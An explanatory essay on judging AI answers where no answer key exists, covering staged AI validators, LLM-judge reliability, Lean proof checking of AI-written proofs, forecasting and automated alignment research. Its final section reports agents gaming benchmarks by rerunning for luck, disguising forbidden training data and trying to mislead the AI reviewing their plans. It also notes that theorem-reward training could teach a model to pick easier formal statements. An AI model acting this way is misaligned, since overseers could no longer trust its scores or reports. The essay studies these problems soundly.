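Nie and colleagues had no correct answers to mark against, so they built *validators*, AI judges that check an answer in stages. In the first stage, the AI works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one. In the second, it looks for factual and logical errors, and in the third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage runs three times, and an answer advances only if it passes all three times.

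Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 AI answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers. Only 65 of the AI answers were correct. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages and adds a hypothetical judge that rejects every answer.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple instruction | 59 of 65 | 386 of 435 | 22% |
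| Best validator (two models) | 16 of 65 | 24 of 435 | 85% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 65 | 0 of 435 | 87% |

Claude approved about 90% of right answers and about 90% of wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information. The best validator's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5, the same figure as for the judge in the example of 100 answers. But right answers were so rare that 24 of the 40 answers the validator approved were wrong.

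This is why Nie and colleagues use validators to rule answers out rather than to certify them. Of the 40 approved answers, 16 (40%) are right, compared with 65 (13%) of the original 500. Reading only the approved answers saves an expert a lot of time, but the validator also rejects 49 of the 65 right answers.

Adding more checks did not reliably help. When Nie and colleagues ran a validator based on OpenAI's o3 for five rounds instead of three, the share of approved answers that were right fell from 31% to 26%, and the validator also approved fewer of the right answers. One would expect this if the rounds shared most of their errors.

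### Whether checking improves faster than answering

UQ also offers evidence that checking answers is easier than producing them. From o3-mini to the more capable o3, accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy at answering. On the exam questions, o3 answered only 20% correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers.

Those two percentages are hard to compare. Guessing at random gives the right verdict half the time but almost never gives the right answer to an open-ended question. When most answers are wrong, a judge can also become more accurate just by rejecting more of them.

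The improvement seems partly real. With the same simple instruction, approval by o3-mini multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.1, and approval by o3 multiplied them by about 1.7. So o3 was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as stricter, though its approval was still weak evidence that an answer was right. A model that was better at answering questions was not always better at checking answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was a worse judge when neither used the staged checks.

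### What the experts confirmed

The best model, o3-pro, passed the validator on 75 of the 500 open questions, or 15%. At least one model passed on 144 questions. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked the answers to 91 of these and confirmed 10, six of them in mathematics. A common fault was citing nonexistent references, which the validator couldn't detect because it didn't search the web.

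Ten out of 91 probably understates the validator's accuracy, because wrong answers are easier to refute than right answers are to confirm, so wrong answers were overrepresented among those checked. The success rate would be 7% if none of the other 53 questions were answered correctly and 44% if all of them were.

In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed 10 solved questions. GPT-5's answers had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any earlier model's, but none had been confirmed. The answers may have been wrong, or nobody may have checked them. Either way, a developer who used the validator's approval as a reward would have ranked GPT-5 first.

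Nobody has measured how many right answers the validator rejected. On the exam questions, the versions based on o3 rejected between two-thirds and three-quarters of the right answers. If the same was true of the open questions, some of the 356 without a passing answer may have had a right one that no expert read.

### Taking the reference answers away

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, show how much a strong AI judge depends on having the answer. They wrote 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskite, a family of crystalline materials, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 devices. A small AI model then answered each question six times, using a different method of finding information each time or none at all, and got 20.4% right.

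Han and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge these answers and measured its agreement with the truth by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that agree with the truth, and $p_e$ is the share that would agree if the judge gave the same number of approvals at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

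Without the reference answers, Claude agreed with the truth on 84.9% of the answers. It approved 23.0% of them, and 20.4% were right, so random verdicts would have agreed on

$$p_e = 0.230 \times 0.204 + 0.770 \times 0.796 \approx 0.66.$$

Kappa is therefore about (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.56. Most of the 85% agreement would be expected by chance, because most answers were wrong and Claude rejected most answers.

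| What the judge could see | Kappa | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Question, answer and retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

Letting Claude read the eight passages the answering model had found hardly helped, because eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. In this condition, Claude judged 20.8% of the answers to be right. This was almost exactly the true figure, but only because the right answers it rejected roughly cancelled out the wrong ones it approved. A developer who compared only the totals would have concluded that Claude was an accurate judge.

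The most accurate answering method also produced the most convincing mistakes. The small model was right 52.6% of the time when it could query the database directly. When Claude saw only the question and answer, it approved 46.6% of this method's wrong answers, compared with between 6% and 11% for methods that relied on searching text. A badly written query can still return a precise number, which looks no different from a correct one.

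Anyone with the database could compute the answers to these questions, so they were not open. But a judge without the data is in much the same position as one facing a question nobody has answered. Claude did worst on comparisons between materials and on trends over several years, where its kappa was at most 0.09. The answers to those questions depend on many studies at once, which makes them more like evidence questions than questions about a figure in a single paper.

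### Testing a solution by what it helps to solve

Judges might do better by testing what follows from an answer. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI a proposed solution to a research-level mathematics problem and asked it to solve related problems whose answers were known. They scored the proposed solution by how often the AI solved the related problems. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on those problems.

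Each problem had nine AI solutions, four right and five wrong, so a random choice would be right about 44% of the time. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B simply read and rated the solutions, its top choice was right 67% of the time. When the choice was based on the related problems, it was right 76% of the time. A reward model built for mathematics did far worse than chance, ranking a right solution first only 8% of the time. Its errors were clearly systematic, because random errors would have brought the figure towards 44%, not below it.

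This method still needs known answers, although to related questions instead of the original one. Mathematicians who had solved the original problem wrote the related ones and designed them to be easy for anyone who understood it. It would be harder to tell which questions are related to a problem that nobody has solved. Son and colleagues also didn't train a model to score well on the test, so it is unclear whether a model could learn to write solutions that are wrong but useful as hints.

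### A proof that nine mathematicians rewrote

A finished proof gives judges much more to evaluate, but it can be convincing and false. Son and colleagues cite two researchers who used ChatGPT to prove a new theorem and found that about 80% of its arguments were wrong. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple optimisation problems that nobody had yet solved. Its proofs for the three easier problems were nearly correct, and one refuted what they had expected to be true. Its proofs for the two harder problems had serious flaws, but they looked plausible at first, so a judge who didn't read them closely could have approved them.

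In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that points in a square grid give slightly more than $n$ pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model proved that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs.

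Expert opinion would have been a bad guide to whether this discrete geometry conjecture was true. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the prevailing belief was that the grid was essentially the best arrangement. Scientific American reports that experts had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than trying to disprove it. If an AI had answered only "the conjecture is false", most experts would probably have rejected the correct answer.

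Drawing the points would not have shown whether the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was correct, so the proof was the only usable evidence. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians work out one explicit value of $\varepsilon$, about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. At that value, $n^{\varepsilon}$ reaches 2 only when $n$, the number of points, has more than $10^{36}$ digits.

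Alon and colleagues, a group of nine specialists, approved the AI's proof and rewrote it in a shorter and more general form, which is hard to do without following every step. The AI had used many prime numbers at one point, and Will Sawin, one of the specialists, saw that a single prime was enough. The group could also tell which parts were new and which came from earlier work. Human approval is most reliable when it rests on this kind of checking, but here it took nine specialists to check one proof.

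### What a proof checker settles

A computer can check a proof without specialists. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and stated axioms.

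*Beyond the Library* (2026) presents an AI system that translated the proof of the unit distance result into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation takes two older theorems as given, and people compared the theorems' statements with the original papers by hand. Lean's kernel could confirm that the new result follows from these theorems, but not that the theorems are true.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, relied from the start on Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs written in Lean. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their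 own computers, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library had certified it as correct, though no human had read it through.

Faults in the kernel are a smaller worry. Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected what it would accept as proved, but several independently written checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

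A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it is or who wrote it. Fukui, a psychiatrist, describes his own attempt to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer, without looking for an error, thought the 60-page proof very unlikely to be right and advised him to write it in Lean. When he did, he had to state one step as a separate claim and saw that he had never proved it. He had shown that a certain formula is not itself a square, but he needed to show that its value is never a square. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square, when $t$ is 0.

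The reviewer's rejection and the failed check both counted against the proof, but only the check showed what was missing. If an AI received the reviewer's verdict as a reward, it would learn that such claims are unpopular, but it could learn what to work on next from the claim that the check found unproved.

### Whether the theorem is the one people asked for

According to Lean's manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning. The kernel can't verify this match because it has no access to what people intended.

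Small details can determine whether a formal statement matches the original problem. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so it assigns one. Fukui reports that an early version of the formal statement depended on this arbitrary value. If it had been zero, the point 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. The assigned value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

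Experts had written and corrected that statement years before anyone proved it, and people used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Fukui argues that a statement chosen by the author of the proof deserves more scrutiny. The same caution applies to training, because an AI that writes the formal statement and earns a reward for any checked theorem could learn to choose statements that sound like the question but are easier to prove.

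OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that around 45% came with some Lean code, and that OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error.

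Some of the code proves less than the paper it accompanies. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's count of about 38 theorems, out of 290, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have approved results that Lean's kernel had not checked.

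People also disputed whether the formal statement was faithful when OpenAI proved in September 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, released the following month, received both a computer check and a human verdict. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee also found that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. A computer check can't establish who deserves credit, or whether a formal definition of "exists" is the one that physicists and mathematicians had in mind.

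Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem matters or why it is true. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, but somebody has to decide which of 722 manuscripts deserve attention. Understanding a proof takes longer still. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewritten version had reduced the proof to about 113,000 lines, and other mathematicians had proposed a joint project to produce a readable version. Until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't easily use its ideas on other problems. A developer who wanted AI to explain its answers to mathematical questions would still need human approval for the explanations.

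### Forecasts that events settle

Answers to outcome questions can eventually be checked against the event rather than judged by human approval. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. This is strong evidence because flattery cannot improve a forecast's score, but it covers only questions that events settle.

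Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they acted differently. If a government makes a vaccine compulsory, no one can observe how many people would have died had it remained voluntary. In tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The institute is preparing a new comparison.

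A correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. Suppose a recession makes the opposition likely to win an election and then continues after the vote. "If the opposition wins, the economy will be weak" would be a good forecast, although the opposition did nothing to weaken the economy. A forecaster can try to separate the effect of the opposition winning from the effect of the recession by considering other conditions, such as whether the recession had already begun. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to forecast but not for an AI. At least one company offers something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

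The institute's researchers are testing causal forecasts in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This gives them ground truth about causes, but the game is much simpler than the real world.

Forecasters' good record on one subject may also fail to carry over to another. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, but in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. One such miss is weak evidence of a flaw in their methods, because about one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests a systematic error. Some experts he spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.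 If they do, it could not have been detected from their excellent results on elections.

### An enzyme system of unknown function

An AI can discover something real in science before anyone knows what it is. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and discovered a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

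The announcement made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Other biologists can look up the sequences and check how closely they resemble known systems, but only laboratory tests can show what the enzymes do. Until those tests are done, experts who call the system promising are judging a prediction, much as doctors in 1983 could only say that bacteria might cause ulcers.

Whether the discovery was new and whether the AI made it are historical questions. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could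 not read them.

How much the finding shows about AI judgement depends on whether Claude's agents reached it without any help from the Copenhagen team's work. If they did, the agreement is good evidence that both had noticed something real. If information passed from one to the other, the second result adds much less. A laboratory test could establish what the enzymes do, but not whether the two results were independent.

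### Alignment research scored by benchmarks

Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI doing alignment research that people can't judge well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to avoid this difficulty in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) by choosing ten problems that benchmarks can score, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train each fault out of small models.

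The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is a third but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

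Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark secret for each fault. The agents' best method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten faults. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

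The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores instead of fixing the fault. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier result. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

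Success on some of the benchmarks still depends partly on an AI judge's approval, because the judge grades free-form answers. The same is true of the separate audit, in which one AI invents difficult situations and rates how the trained model behaves.

The benchmark's safeguard against side effects can miss real declines in ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With only 200 test items for following instructions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of ten falls would have been 1 in 1,024. Any single drop could have been noise, but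 the ten together very probably were not. Chen and colleagues accept that the safeguard rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

They also limit their conclusion to faults that people already know how to measure. A new fault that appears only in more capable models has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to raise. Someone would first have to notice the fault and decide what counts as fixing it. The experiment avoided that kind of fuzzy judgement by using benchmarks.
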